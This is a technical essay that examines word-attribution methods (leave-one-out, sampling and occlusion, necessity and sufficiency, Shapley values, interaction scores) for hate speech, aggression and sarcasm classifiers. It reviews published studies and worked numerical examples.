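Sampling and occlusion replaces the neighbouring words with sampled ones, so a word's score depends less on its original context. In a review that contains "not interesting", ordinary leave-one-out counts "interesting" as evidence for a negative verdict, because removing it makes the prediction less negative. Most sampled neighbours would not negate the word, so sampling and occlusion should show its usual positive effect.

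In a test with BERT on film reviews, the scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the weights of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.22 for leave-one-out with padding. That classifier gives each word the same weight in every context, so the comparison favors a method that averages out context. This is less of a problem for the comparison with human sentiment ratings of whole phrases, where the correlations were 0.66 and 0.41.

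In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied sampling and occlusion to hate speech detection, where a word's usual effect is what matters. Their BERT classifier flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred between Black Africans as hate speech. Sampling and occlusion ranked "jews", "islam" and "muslim" among the 20 words that contributed most to the hate label. They retrained the classifier with a penalty proportional to the squared score of each of 25 group names, so that it learned to give those names little weight by themselves.

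Kennedy and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on posts from the social network Gab and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment. In the table, F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged. "News" is the percentage of articles that the classifier correctly did not flag. The penalties use the weaker of two strengths that Kennedy and colleagues tried.

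| Classifier | F1, Kennedy and colleagues | News, Kennedy and colleagues | F1, Purohit and colleagues | News, Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on leave-one-out scores | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on sampling-and-occlusion scores | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

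Purohit and colleagues got lower results in most cells and concluded that they had not reproduced the Gab findings. But in both studies, the penalty on sampling-and-occlusion scores gave the best hate speech detection, while the cruder methods prevented more false alarms on news. A second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, gives less support. Kennedy and colleagues reported that the stronger penalty raised accuracy on news from 92.3% to 95.4%. Purohit and colleagues count Stormfront as reproduced, but in their results it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

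Averaging over neighbouring words helps show whether a classifier treats "muslim" as suspect wherever it appears. It is a poor guide to posts whose meaning depends on those neighbours. Take the pupil's remark "I'm so happy the teacher gave me all this homework". The sarcasm comes from the clash between "happy" and "homework". A language model that fills in likely words around "happy" would tend to supply things that please people, such as a good mark or a day off, and the clash would disappear from nearly every sample. The score would then describe the effect of "happy" in sincere sentences. Deleting "happy" leaves an odd sentence, but it keeps "homework".

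## What the score shows about cause: necessity, sufficiency and words that act together

Chakraborty and Masud describe the causal importance score as a way to examine causality at the level of single words. This is right in a narrow sense, because computing the score changes only whether one word is present. The other words, the classifier and the label being scored stay the same. Statisticians call such a deliberate change an intervention. If deleting "liar" lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.94 to 0.70, the deletion caused the fall, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

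A classifier can process the same post with and without a word, so the word's score is a measured effect in that post and requires no control group. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time, so they have to compare groups and report an average.

The score measures a word's effect on the classifier's output. How "liar" affects a reader is a separate causal question that would take an experiment on people to answer. Why the post deserves its label is a third question, and the answer depends on how the annotation guidelines define the label and sometimes on who wrote to whom. A classifier can reach the right label through a word that has no effect on readers and is not a reason for the label.

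Chakraborty and Masud also apply the term "causality" to categories, but much more loosely. Their group ran chi-square tests on pairs of labels and found that an overtly aggressive text had a 25% higher chance of being hateful than texts in other classes, while knowing that a text was not aggressive lowered the chance by 50%. These results show only associations, because the group did not test whether making a post less aggressive also made it less hateful.

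### When "a" and "on" count as evidence of aggression

Social work researchers suggested that software that detects aggression and grief in posts by gang-involved young people, in cities such as Chicago, could help outreach workers step in before anyone retaliated. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, examined the best classifier then available for the task. They computed causal importance scores by replacing each token with an unknown-word token, then looked at the two highest-scoring words in each of the 419 tweets classified as aggressive.

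Many of these words were curses or words like "dead". But "a" ranked first in 15 tweets and second in 32, and "on" ranked first in 24 and second in 51. Neither word expresses aggression, so the classifier had presumably learned accidental differences in how people wrote. Zhong and colleagues worried that wrong labels could help to criminalise young Black and Latino people, whom the authorities already too often treat as suspects.

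Masking leaves a gap in the text, and the gap itself could explain these scores. Zhong and colleagues ran two checks. First, they dropped the least influential word from each tweet and recomputed the scores. The top word stayed on top in 379 of the 419 tweets and fell to second place in another 33, so the scores were much steadier than those Feng and colleagues had seen in question answering. The second check is stronger because it inserts a word and so leaves no gap. They added "a" or "on" to tweets at the position that a language model rated most natural, and kept the 800 most natural results for each word. The classifier's label changed from non-aggressive to aggressive for about 3% of the tweets with an added "a" and 5% of those with an added "on". These percentages are small, but the words are so common that a deployed system would mislabel many people's tweets.

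Zhong and colleagues also asked experts on the community to highlight the smallest set of words whose removal would make them stop considering a tweet aggressive. This is also a leave-out test, applied to readers. Of the 329 tweets labeled aggressive, 274 contained such words. In the other 55, the experts inferred aggression from something outside the wording, such as earlier posts, an exchange with a member of a rival gang or a picture. A word score for one of those 55 tweets can accurately describe the classifier and still be unrelated to the reason for the label.

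### Causal mediation analysis

For their score, Chakraborty and Masud cite *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). That paper is mainly about which parts of a model carry an effect from the input to the output, which the score does not measure.

Mediation analysis comes from fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, and mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the rest of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues apply this method to language models. The treatment is a change to a word in the text, the outcome is a prediction, and the mediators are neurons or attention heads (components that combine information from different words).

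Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues define three effects of this change:

- The **total effect** is the proportional change in the ratio when the new word acts through the whole model. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
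- The **natural direct effect** is the change when the text says "man" but the researcher holds one mediator, such as a neuron, at the value it had for "nurse".
- The **natural indirect effect** is the change when the text still says "nurse" but the researcher sets the mediator to the value it would have had for "man".

The causal importance score is a kind of total effect, because it compares the outputs for two versions of a text and involves no mediator. It removes a word and takes the difference in probability, whereas Vig and colleagues replace a word and take a ratio. To test whether "liar" raises confidence through a particular attention head, a researcher would have to leave the word in the text and alter the head, which requires access to the model's internals. The citation therefore supports treating a change to the input as an intervention, but the score itself is the older leave-one-out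 method.

One result from Vig and colleagues bears directly on word scores. In a linear model, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Neural networks are not linear, and this equality can fail when the effect of the treatment depends on the value of the mediator. It held approximately for attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Adding up the effects of separate components was less reliable. In the small version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of all the neurons, measured one at a time, added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues could distinguish these two cases only by changing many components at once, because separate measurements don't show how components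 act together. Scores for single words have the same limitation.

### A graded "but for" test

Lawyers and philosophers often test whether something caused an outcome by asking if the outcome would have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and to David Lewis, who made it precise in 1973. By Lewis's definition, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Lewis later allowed for causes that influence how or when an event happens, not only whether it does.

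The causal importance score is a graded version of this test. A strict version would record only whether removing the word changes the label, while the score records how far the classifier's confidence falls. Both measure necessity, which is how much the prediction depends on the word being present.

The test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, the bottle would still break without Suzy's rock or without Billy's. By the test, then, neither rock caused the breakage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller warns that researchers who switch off one part of a neural network at a time will miss such causes, and that measuring how much the outcome changes, rather than just whether it changes, doesn't solve the problem if the second cause adds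 little once the first is present.

Mueller writes about neurons and similar components, and he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this simultaneous kind of overdetermination inside a large language model. Usually each component adds its own measurable effect. There is better reason to expect overdetermination among the words of an abusive post, because the meaning of the label can make words redundant. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) states the rule that a text is toxic if it contains even one contributing factor. Under that rule, removing one of two insults leaves the post toxic, so both insults will get low scores if the classifier has learned the rule well.

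Mueller argues that the missed causes would not be random, because some kinds of phenomena may be more redundant than others, and a researcher would systematically overlook those. He recommends adding a cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. Zhong and colleagues tested additions when they inserted "a" and "on".

The "but for" test can also fail when one cause stops another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her because she is a woman. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the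 test, though her gender was clearly the reason.

The theory of actual causality, associated with Joseph Halpern, handles this case by holding some facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check. If that stays true while her gender changes, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. No choice of fixed facts makes her credit score a cause. But the number of possible sets of facts grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in one benchmark the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore sample the sets and average over them. For each set, they combine a check of sufficiency (whether the outcome persists with the factor as it was) with a check of necessity (whether the outcome changes when the factor changes). They call the resulting graded score probabilistic causal impact. It still picked out the correct cause 85% of the time with as many as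 89 variables.

The method requires a causal model, a description of how the factors affect one another as well as the outcome. The bank's lending rules provide one. For a tweet, the model would have to describe how a writer's choice of one word influences the others, and text classifiers do not come with such a model. A researcher could use the classifier's own layers as the causal model, but the facts to hold fixed would then be neuron values, which leads back to mediation analysis. Checking sufficiency alongside necessity is easier to apply to text.

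### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives each word two scores, necessity and sufficiency, instead of one. Its example is the sentence "I hate women", scored for hate speech. In a good classifier, "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. Sufficiency is the extent to which the prediction holds when the word stays and the rest of the text changes. It should be low for "women", because the classifier should not flag every sentence containing the word.

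To estimate the necessity of "women", the method masks random sets of words that always include it, fills the gaps with new text, and measures how often the hateful label disappears. To estimate sufficiency, it masks random sets that never include "women" and measures how often the label survives. A language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens. Each word needs about 100 altered texts, so the method takes far more computation than leave-one-out.

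Balkır and colleagues trained the language model only on harmless texts. A model that had also learned from hateful ones might surround "Muslims" with abuse. A classifier would then correctly flag the result, and "Muslims" would look sufficient even though the filler caused the flag. The filler is not always fluent and sometimes changes more than intended. For example, one variant of "I hate [group]" was "This is a subreddit I hate."

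One of their examples shows how the two scores depend on each other. For a classifier trained to detect hate speech, the necessity of "disgust" in "These women disgust me so much" was 0.96. When "Muslims" replaced "women", it fell to 0.20. The sufficiency of "women" was 0.30, and that of "Muslims" was 1. When one word is enough for the label, the others are no longer necessary. The low score for "disgust" in the second sentence therefore reflects the classifier's treatment of "Muslims" more than it reflects the verb.

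Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers on three collections of posts, using labels for hate and for broader abuse. They computed the scores on plainly hateful test sentences, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly statements about the same groups, such as "I live with two [group]". The table names each classifier by its training collection.

| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless statements about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless statements about Muslims flagged |
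|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Classifiers for which a group's name was nearly sufficient also raised the most false alarms about that group. The sample is small, with only six classifiers and two groups, but the two measures were closely related even though they came from different sentences.

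Necessity was related to a different kind of error. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both group names (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"), and it flagged 72% of abusive statements about individuals and 37% of hostile statements about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged no statements of either kind. The comparison on individuals is a little unfair because "You make me sick" is arguably abuse, which an abuse classifier is meant to flag, but flagging statements about objects is harder to justify.

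These scores are local, since they describe how a word works in one sentence and its close variants. A word or concept is globally sufficient if the classifier applies the label wherever that word or concept occurs. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested three public classifiers on 140 hateful sentences like "[Group] are disgusting" and 140 harmless ones like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Over a wide range of thresholds, all three flagged most sentences of both types. Nejadgholi and colleagues measured accuracy at every threshold and subtracted the average from 1, so a classifier that couldn't separate the two types would score 0.50. One classifier scored 0.50, and the others 0.40 and 0.41. Leave-one-out scores on the hateful sentences alone would not have exposed the problem, because "disgusting"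 would probably score high whether the classifier took account of its context or reacted to the word everywhere.

Necessity and sufficiency also diverge in much larger models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, GPT and Gemini models 100 prompts, each made of an ordinary request plus three or four risky segments, such as a jailbreak attempt or profanity. The models rated each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and listed the three features they rated as most influential. To measure a feature's necessity, Pawar and colleagues deleted its segment and recorded how often the rating changed. To measure its sufficiency, they deleted the other risky segments and recorded how often the rating stayed the same. The correlation between the two rankings of the listed features ranged from 0.38 to 0.87, depending on the model. In a second task, where the models matched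 clients with financial advisers, it was only 0.18 to 0.35. Rankings of three items are noisy, and a one-point change in the risk rating counted as a change. Even so, a list of "important" features could look quite different depending on whether importance means necessity or sufficiency.

### Words, pairs and triples on their own

The simplest check of sufficiency is to delete everything except the word. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) do this with single words, adjacent pairs and triples in Telugu, Hindi and English posts. They run the classifier on each fragment and take the absolute difference between that output and the output for the full text. A word's score combines the average differences for the fragments that contain it, with weights of 0.5 for single words, 0.3 for pairs and 0.2 for triples.

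Including pairs and triples lets a word's neighbours affect its score. But the formula as printed oddly gives almost no credit to a word that nearly reproduces the prediction by itself. Suppose a classifier gives an insulting post 0.94, "liar" alone 0.90 and "are" alone 0.10. The differences from the full post's score are 0.04 for "liar" and 0.84 for "are", so "are" gets far more credit. If a small difference counted as strong evidence, the ranking would make sense as a measure of sufficiency.

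Rehman and colleagues nevertheless report that their method matched the words human annotators had marked more closely than LIME did. With one multilingual classifier, the overlap (F1) rose from 0.31 to 0.39 in Hindi, from 0.39 to 0.41 in English and from 0.51 to 0.53 in Telugu. The printed formula does not obviously explain these gains, and the software may apply it differently.

Rehman and colleagues' evaluation of the complete system, which adds words suggested by the language model Llama 3.1, is easier to interpret. It tests the top five words as a group. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when a mask replaces those words, so it measures how necessary the group is. They define sufficiency as the fall in confidence when only those words remain, so a low number means that the words are sufficient. Comprehensiveness was 0.84 in English and 0.75 in Hindi, while sufficiency was 0.05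 in English and 0.48 in Hindi. The top words in Hindi were therefore nearly as necessary as those in English, but they left out much of what the classifier used. The two languages had different underlying classifiers, so the gap may not come from Hindi itself.

### The interaction between two words

Groups of words can have effects that their members' separate scores do not reveal. For two words a and b, the interaction is

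I(a,b) = p(full) − p(without a) − p(without b) + p(without both)

where each p is the confidence in the label. The formula equals the sum of the two words' causal importance scores minus their joint effect, which is the fall in confidence when both disappear. If the interaction is zero, the separate scores add up correctly. If it is negative, they understate what the words do together, and if it is positive, they count some of the same effect twice.

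These two cases use invented numbers and lie near opposite extremes. The classifier scores "You are a liar and a fraud" for overt aggression and "I love being ignored" for sarcasm.

| | "liar" and "fraud" | "love" and "ignored" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, full text | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Without the first word | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Without the second word | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Without both | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Score of the first word | 0.02 | 0.75 |
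| Score of the second word | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Joint effect | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Interaction | −0.73 | +0.73 |

Removing both insults lowers confidence by 0.78, although their individual scores are only 0.02 and 0.03. The insults are redundant, since each is nearly sufficient on its own to keep the label. A moderator who saw only the individual scores would conclude that neither word mattered much.

The scores for "love" and "ignored" add up to 1.55, although confidence can fall by at most 1. Each word is necessary because the sarcasm depends on the clash between them, but neither is sufficient. Without "ignored", adding "love" raises confidence only from 0.08 to 0.10. The score of 0.75 for "love" therefore depends on both words, and a reader could easily mistake it for a property of "love" alone.

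The formula also equals the effect of a with b present minus the effect of a with b absent. This is 0.02 − 0.75 = −0.73 for "liar" and 0.75 − 0.02 = +0.73 for "love". A causal importance score measures only the effect with all other words present, so "liar" gets the smaller of its two effects and "love" gets the larger.

Part of the negative interaction comes from the probability scale, which leaves little room for increases near 1. If each insult added the same fixed amount to the log-odds, with no overlap, confidence with a single insult would be 0.78 and the interaction in probability would still be −0.38. The insults in the table overlap even in log-odds, where their interaction is −3.6. For the sarcastic sentence, the interaction in log-odds is +3.7. Both interactions have the same sign on either scale, but someone who finds a modest negative interaction in probability should check the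 log-odds before calling the words redundant.

### What Shapley values and pairwise scores add

If only two words vary and the rest of the sentence stays fixed, a word's Shapley value is the average of its effects with the other word present and absent. For "liar", that is (0.02 + 0.75)/2 = 0.385, and for "fraud" it is (0.03 + 0.76)/2 = 0.395. The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.78, whereas the leave-one-out scores are only 0.02 and 0.03.

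For "love", the Shapley value is (0.75 + 0.02)/2 = 0.385, and for "ignored" it is (0.80 + 0.07)/2 = 0.435. These add up to 0.82, which removes the double counting. But "love" now has exactly the same value as "liar", even though "love" is necessary and nowhere near sufficient, while "liar" is close to sufficient and hardly necessary. In general, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out score minus half the interaction, so it divides the interaction equally between the words and doesn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative.

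This happens with real classifiers too. Balkır and colleagues trained six, and in two of them, the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, "Muslims" had similar average SHAP scores (0.39 and 0.37). Yet one flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims and the other flagged 22%. The word's sufficiency (0.82 against 0.41) and necessity (0.65 against 0.83) differed much more between the two classifiers than its SHAP scores did.

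A pairwise score measures the interaction between two words, so it distinguishes the insults from the sarcastic sentence. Scoring every pair in a post of n words takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs, or 254 for a 22-word tweet. That is eleven times as many as leave-one-out needs, but far fewer than the 4.2 million needed for exact Shapley values. The method also produces 231 pair scores to read instead of 22 word scores.

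*Explaining Explanations* found the same kind of redundancy in a trained sentiment classifier, using a gradient-based relative of the pairwise score.

The method, integrated Hessians, measures how the slope for one word changes as another word changes, and it needs access to the model's internals. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) added more and more negative adjectives to the word "movie" and found that the adjectives' interactions with one another became increasingly positive. The sign is the opposite of that for the two insults because the adjectives lower the model's output for positive sentiment, and each added adjective had less of that output left to remove.

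Pairwise interaction scores can fail to show redundancy among three or more words. Suppose a post contains three insults, and the classifier's confidence is 0.98 on the full post, 0.97 with any one insult removed, 0.95 with any two removed and 0.20 with all three removed. The interaction of any pair is 0.98 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 0.95 = −0.01, so the pairwise scores barely reflect the redundancy. Each insult would have a Shapley value of 0.26. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) notes this limitation for larger groups and describes a method, Archipelago, that first looks for groups of interacting words and then scores each group as a whole.

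Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing every combination. Applied to words, this means deleting the highest-scoring word, rescoring the rest, and repeating. For a 22-word tweet, a second round adds 21 runs, for a total of 44. Deleting "fraud" first raises the score of "liar" from 0.02 to 0.75, while deleting "ignored" first lowers the score of "love" from 0.75 to 0.02. A third round, with 20 more runs, would reveal the three insults. But the search can delete the wrong word first, because redundant words have low scores. In a long post, it would delete a comma or an "a" with a score of 0.04 before "liar" or "fraud".

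## Why the scores vary more for sarcasm than for overt aggression

Redundant insults score low when a researcher removes them one at a time, which may help explain a puzzling result from Hinglish posts. The result comes from *Does aggression lead to hate?* (Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), the study that Chakraborty and Masud summarise. Sengupta and colleagues joined five Hinglish datasets, filled in missing labels with pseudo-labels, and trained one multi-task model to predict all the categories. They then computed a causal importance score for every word in a sentence.

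The mean score was near zero in every category. The variance was low for overt aggression and hate, and higher for sarcasm, humour and covert aggression. This pattern may seem surprising, because an insult is often the whole reason for calling a post overtly aggressive. Removing it should therefore have a large effect, whereas a sarcastic post may contain no single telling word. Chakraborty and Masud attribute the result to puns and wordplay, which change the polarity of words in context.

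The summary gives no variance figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. It also doesn't specify the removal method or whether the scores for sarcasm come from sarcastic posts only or from all posts. It doesn't report whether the variance for stance is high or low.

### Five datasets gathered in five ways

The table describes the datasets from Kumar and colleagues (aggression), Bohra and colleagues (hate), Khandelwal and colleagues (humour), and Swami and colleagues (sarcasm and stance). The agreement figures are corrected for chance, except, apparently, the one for aggression.

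| Category | Posts | Posts with the label | Where the posts came from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | About 18,000 tweets and 21,000 Facebook comments | Given only in charts | Over 40 Facebook pages; hashtags on contentious themes | 72% |
| Hate | 4,575 tweets | 1,661 (36%) | Hashtags and keywords on politics, protests and riots | 0.98 |
| Humour | 3,453 tweets | 1,755 (51%) | Sports, politics and entertainment | 0.82 |
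| Sarcasm | 5,250 tweets | 504 (10%) | #sarcasm and #irony; topic keywords | 0.79 |
| Stance | 3,545 tweets | 964 in favour (27%), 647 against (18%) | "notebandi" and "demonetisation" | 0.82 |

To build the sarcasm dataset, Swami and colleagues searched for tweets with #sarcasm or #irony and sorted them by hand. They found more non-sarcastic tweets by searching for "bollywood", "cricket" and "politics" and excluding any with either hashtag. They then deleted the hashtags from a random subset of the sarcastic tweets and left them in the rest. A few non-sarcastic tweets also kept theirs. The paper doesn't give the number of sarcastic tweets that still have a hashtag, but in those tweets the hashtag almost gives the classifier the label.

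If Sengupta and colleagues used all five datasets in full, they had about 55,800 posts. Around 70% of these have a human label for aggression, compared with 9% for sarcasm, 8% for hate and 6% for humour. All other labels would be pseudo-labels.

Overt and covert aggression offer the cleanest comparison because they share a dataset, annotators and a labelling scheme. The scores had low variance for overt aggression and higher variance for covert aggression, so differences between datasets cannot be the whole explanation. However, Kumar and colleagues found that Facebook users were more openly aggressive and Twitter users more covert, so comparing overt with covert posts also partly compares the two platforms.

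### What the variance can measure

Pooling the scores of all words in all posts of a category mixes two kinds of spread:

total variance = average variance within texts + variance of the texts' mean scores

(Both terms on the right weight each text by its number of words.) Suppose every post has two words. In one category, one word in each post scores 0.2 and the other scores −0.2. In another category, both words score 0.2 in half of the posts and −0.2 in the other half. Both categories have a pooled mean of zero and a pooled variance of 0.04, but the variance comes entirely from differences within posts in the first category and from differences between posts in the second.

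The wordplay explanation concerns how much the score of the *same* word changes from post to post. If "happy" scores 0.3 in one tweet and −0.3 in another, context has changed its role. Pooled variance can be high without any such change. A 22-word tweet in which "#sarcasm" scores 0.5 and every other word scores zero would have a mean of 0.023 and a variance of 0.011. A tweet in which eleven words score 0.1 and eleven score −0.1 would have almost the same mean and variance, zero and 0.010, even though its variance comes from many opposing words instead of a single hashtag.

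The mean is even less informative. Words that make little difference pull it towards zero, and positive and negative scores cancel. The probabilities of overt, covert and no aggression also sum to 1, so a word's three scores sum to exactly zero. If the same posts supply the scores for all three labels, the three means must sum to zero as well. Almost any classifier would produce a near-zero mean in every category, whether it relied on insults, hashtags or irrelevant words.

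### Puns and wordplay

Chakraborty and Masud's explanation is plausible for some posts. Sarcastic writers use "happy" about things that make them unhappy, and a pun may give an ordinary word an unusual meaning. If a classifier detected these uses, the scores for such words would vary from post to post.

Wordplay does not describe covert aggression well, however. Kumar and colleagues illustrate that label with the comment "can an anti-national get bail?" The question is hostile, but it contains no pun, and "anti-national" has its usual negative meaning. Puns may also be uncommon in the humour dataset. Of the humorous tweets that Khandelwal and colleagues print, only the one about Anurag Kashyap clearly depends on a double meaning. The others include a joke about the cricketer M. S. Dhoni leaving the World Cup trophy at home and a dialogue about the right shade of green for bangles.

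"Polarity" can also mean either the sentiment of a word or the sign of its causal importance score, and the two need not change together. In the pupil's tweet about homework, the sarcasm reverses the sentiment of "happy", but the word may still support the label "sarcastic". If it does so in most sarcastic tweets that contain it, its score would be consistently positive.

Wordplay raises the variance only if the classifier also responds to the change of sense. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, tested a case where it did not. They trained a network on film reviews, took positive sentences containing "great", and rewrote them with phrases such as "terribly impressive", which gave 66 examples. "Terribly" strengthens the praise in these phrases, but leave-one-out scores gave it an average rank of 1.68, where rank 1 is the most negative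 word in the sentence. Its score hardly changed even though the context had changed its meaning.

Wallace and colleagues blame the use of confidence and propose replacing it with conformity. For each layer of the network, they find the 75 training examples whose internal representations are closest to those of the new text. Conformity is the share of these neighbours that have the predicted label. When they scored words by the fall in conformity, the average rank of "terribly" rose to 7.9. Still, the original scores described the classifier accurately, because its confidence did rise when "terribly" was removed. The network was an LSTM, an older design than BERT, and a newer classifier might handle the phrase better. It is not known whether the Hinglish classifier handled puns well, and this cannot be inferred from a high variance.

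### Saturation

Variance can also differ between categories because the classifier is surer of some labels than of others. If z stands for the log-odds, confidence is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and the slope of p with respect to z is

dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

Removing a word that contributes d to the log-odds therefore lowers confidence by about p(1 − p)d, if d is small. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when confidence is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale. Two words that each contribute 1 to the log-odds can get very different scores:

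| Log-odds before and after removal | Confidence before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 0.993 to 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | 0.622 to 0.378 | 0.245 |

The second score is almost 22 times the first. Variance depends on squared scores, so if all the words in two categories differed by this factor, one category's variance would be about 470 times the other's, even though the words were equally strong evidence. A much smaller gap in confidence, between 0.95 and 0.80, is still enough for an elevenfold difference in variance, because p(1 − p) is 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.16 at 0.80.

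Log-odds are a natural scale for measuring "equal evidence". *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) states that evidence raises the log-odds of a hypothesis by the logarithm of how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an ideal classifier, then, a word that scores 1 using natural logarithms is about 2.7 times as probable in an overtly aggressive post as in other posts, given the rest of the text. Kim and colleagues already scored words this way, but with base-2 logarithms, so a score of 1 means the word doubles the odds.

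A similar problem occurs in data attribution, which traces a model's output back to its training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares two quantities that a researcher might differentiate. With the usual training loss, −ln p, a token's signal shrinks by the factor 1 − p as the model becomes certain of it, so at p = 0.99 only a hundredth is left. With negative log-odds, the signal does not approach zero. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used image classifiers with a planted trigger, so the right explanation was known in advance. Gradient-based and integration-based methods located the trigger better when they explained raw scores instead of probabilities. The choice mattered less as the number of classes grew, which suggests that it could matter a good deal for hate and sarcasm classifiers,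 where there are only two classes.

A decisive word can score higher in a saturated post than in an uncertain one. If an insult contributes 6 to the log-odds of a post that stands at 5, removing it lowers confidence from 0.993 to 0.269, a score of 0.724. Removing the same insult from a post with log-odds of 0.5 gives a score of only 0.618. Saturation therefore produces low variance in scores for overt aggression only if most posts lack such a word, either because the evidence consists of many small pieces or because several strong words are present and removing one leaves the others.

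The published results on these datasets give little reason to assume that the classifier was more confident about overt aggression and hate. Kumar and colleagues reported that their first classifiers barely reached an F1 of 0.70 on the three levels of aggression. Bohra and colleagues' best hate classifier had an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 63.7% for labelling every tweet normal. Sarcasm was easier to classify. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024), in *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies*, trained four multilingual language models on the same sarcasm dataset and got F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.83 for the sarcastic class, which makes up only a tenth of the tweets. On the humour dataset, the same models scored 0.74 to 0.78, while labelling every tweet humorous would score about 0.75.

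If confidence matched accuracy, the classifier would be more confident about sarcasm than about hate, which is the opposite of what the saturation account requires. But Wallace and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks' confidence on new examples far exceeds their accuracy. The derivation shows that saturation could produce a very large gap in variance, but Chakraborty and Masud do not report the confidences needed to tell whether it did.

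### Insults that are redundant or uninformative

Redundant insults such as "liar" and "fraud" each score near zero, while clashing words such as "love" and "ignored" each score high. This difference in how words combine would give sarcasm a higher variance than overt aggression, even without puns. Wallace and colleagues describe the same effect in film reviews. When a review expresses its praise in four separate ways, removing one barely affects conformity, so their method may mark no word as important.

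The account assumes that insults move the classifier, but in the hate dataset they may not. Bohra and colleagues listed 177 Hindi and English hate words from the tweets in their dataset and trained a classifier on those words alone. It was right 64.2% of the time, half a percentage point better than calling every tweet normal. Mazumder and colleagues looked for English words from a published lexicon of hurtful terms and found at least one in 72% of the hateful tweets and 78% of the normal ones. A lexicon that matches so many normal tweets is probably picking up some ordinary words too, but the result makes sense because Bohra and colleagues searched for tweets about riots, protests and politics, so the normal tweets are also full of angry vocabulary.

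If a harsh word is as common in normal tweets as in hateful ones, removing it should not change a classifier's prediction. The word's score will be low because the word is uninformative about this label in this dataset, and removing a second harsh word with it will not reveal a hidden joint effect. Redundancy and uninformativeness both predict low variance for hate, but they have opposite implications for a moderator, because low scores are correct for uninformative words but conceal how much redundant insults matter.

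### Text length

Extra words that score near zero lower the variance, as they did when the five-word insult appeared in a 22-word tweet. If the important words keep their scores, doubling a text's length with such words roughly halves the variance. The low-variance categories may simply have longer texts.

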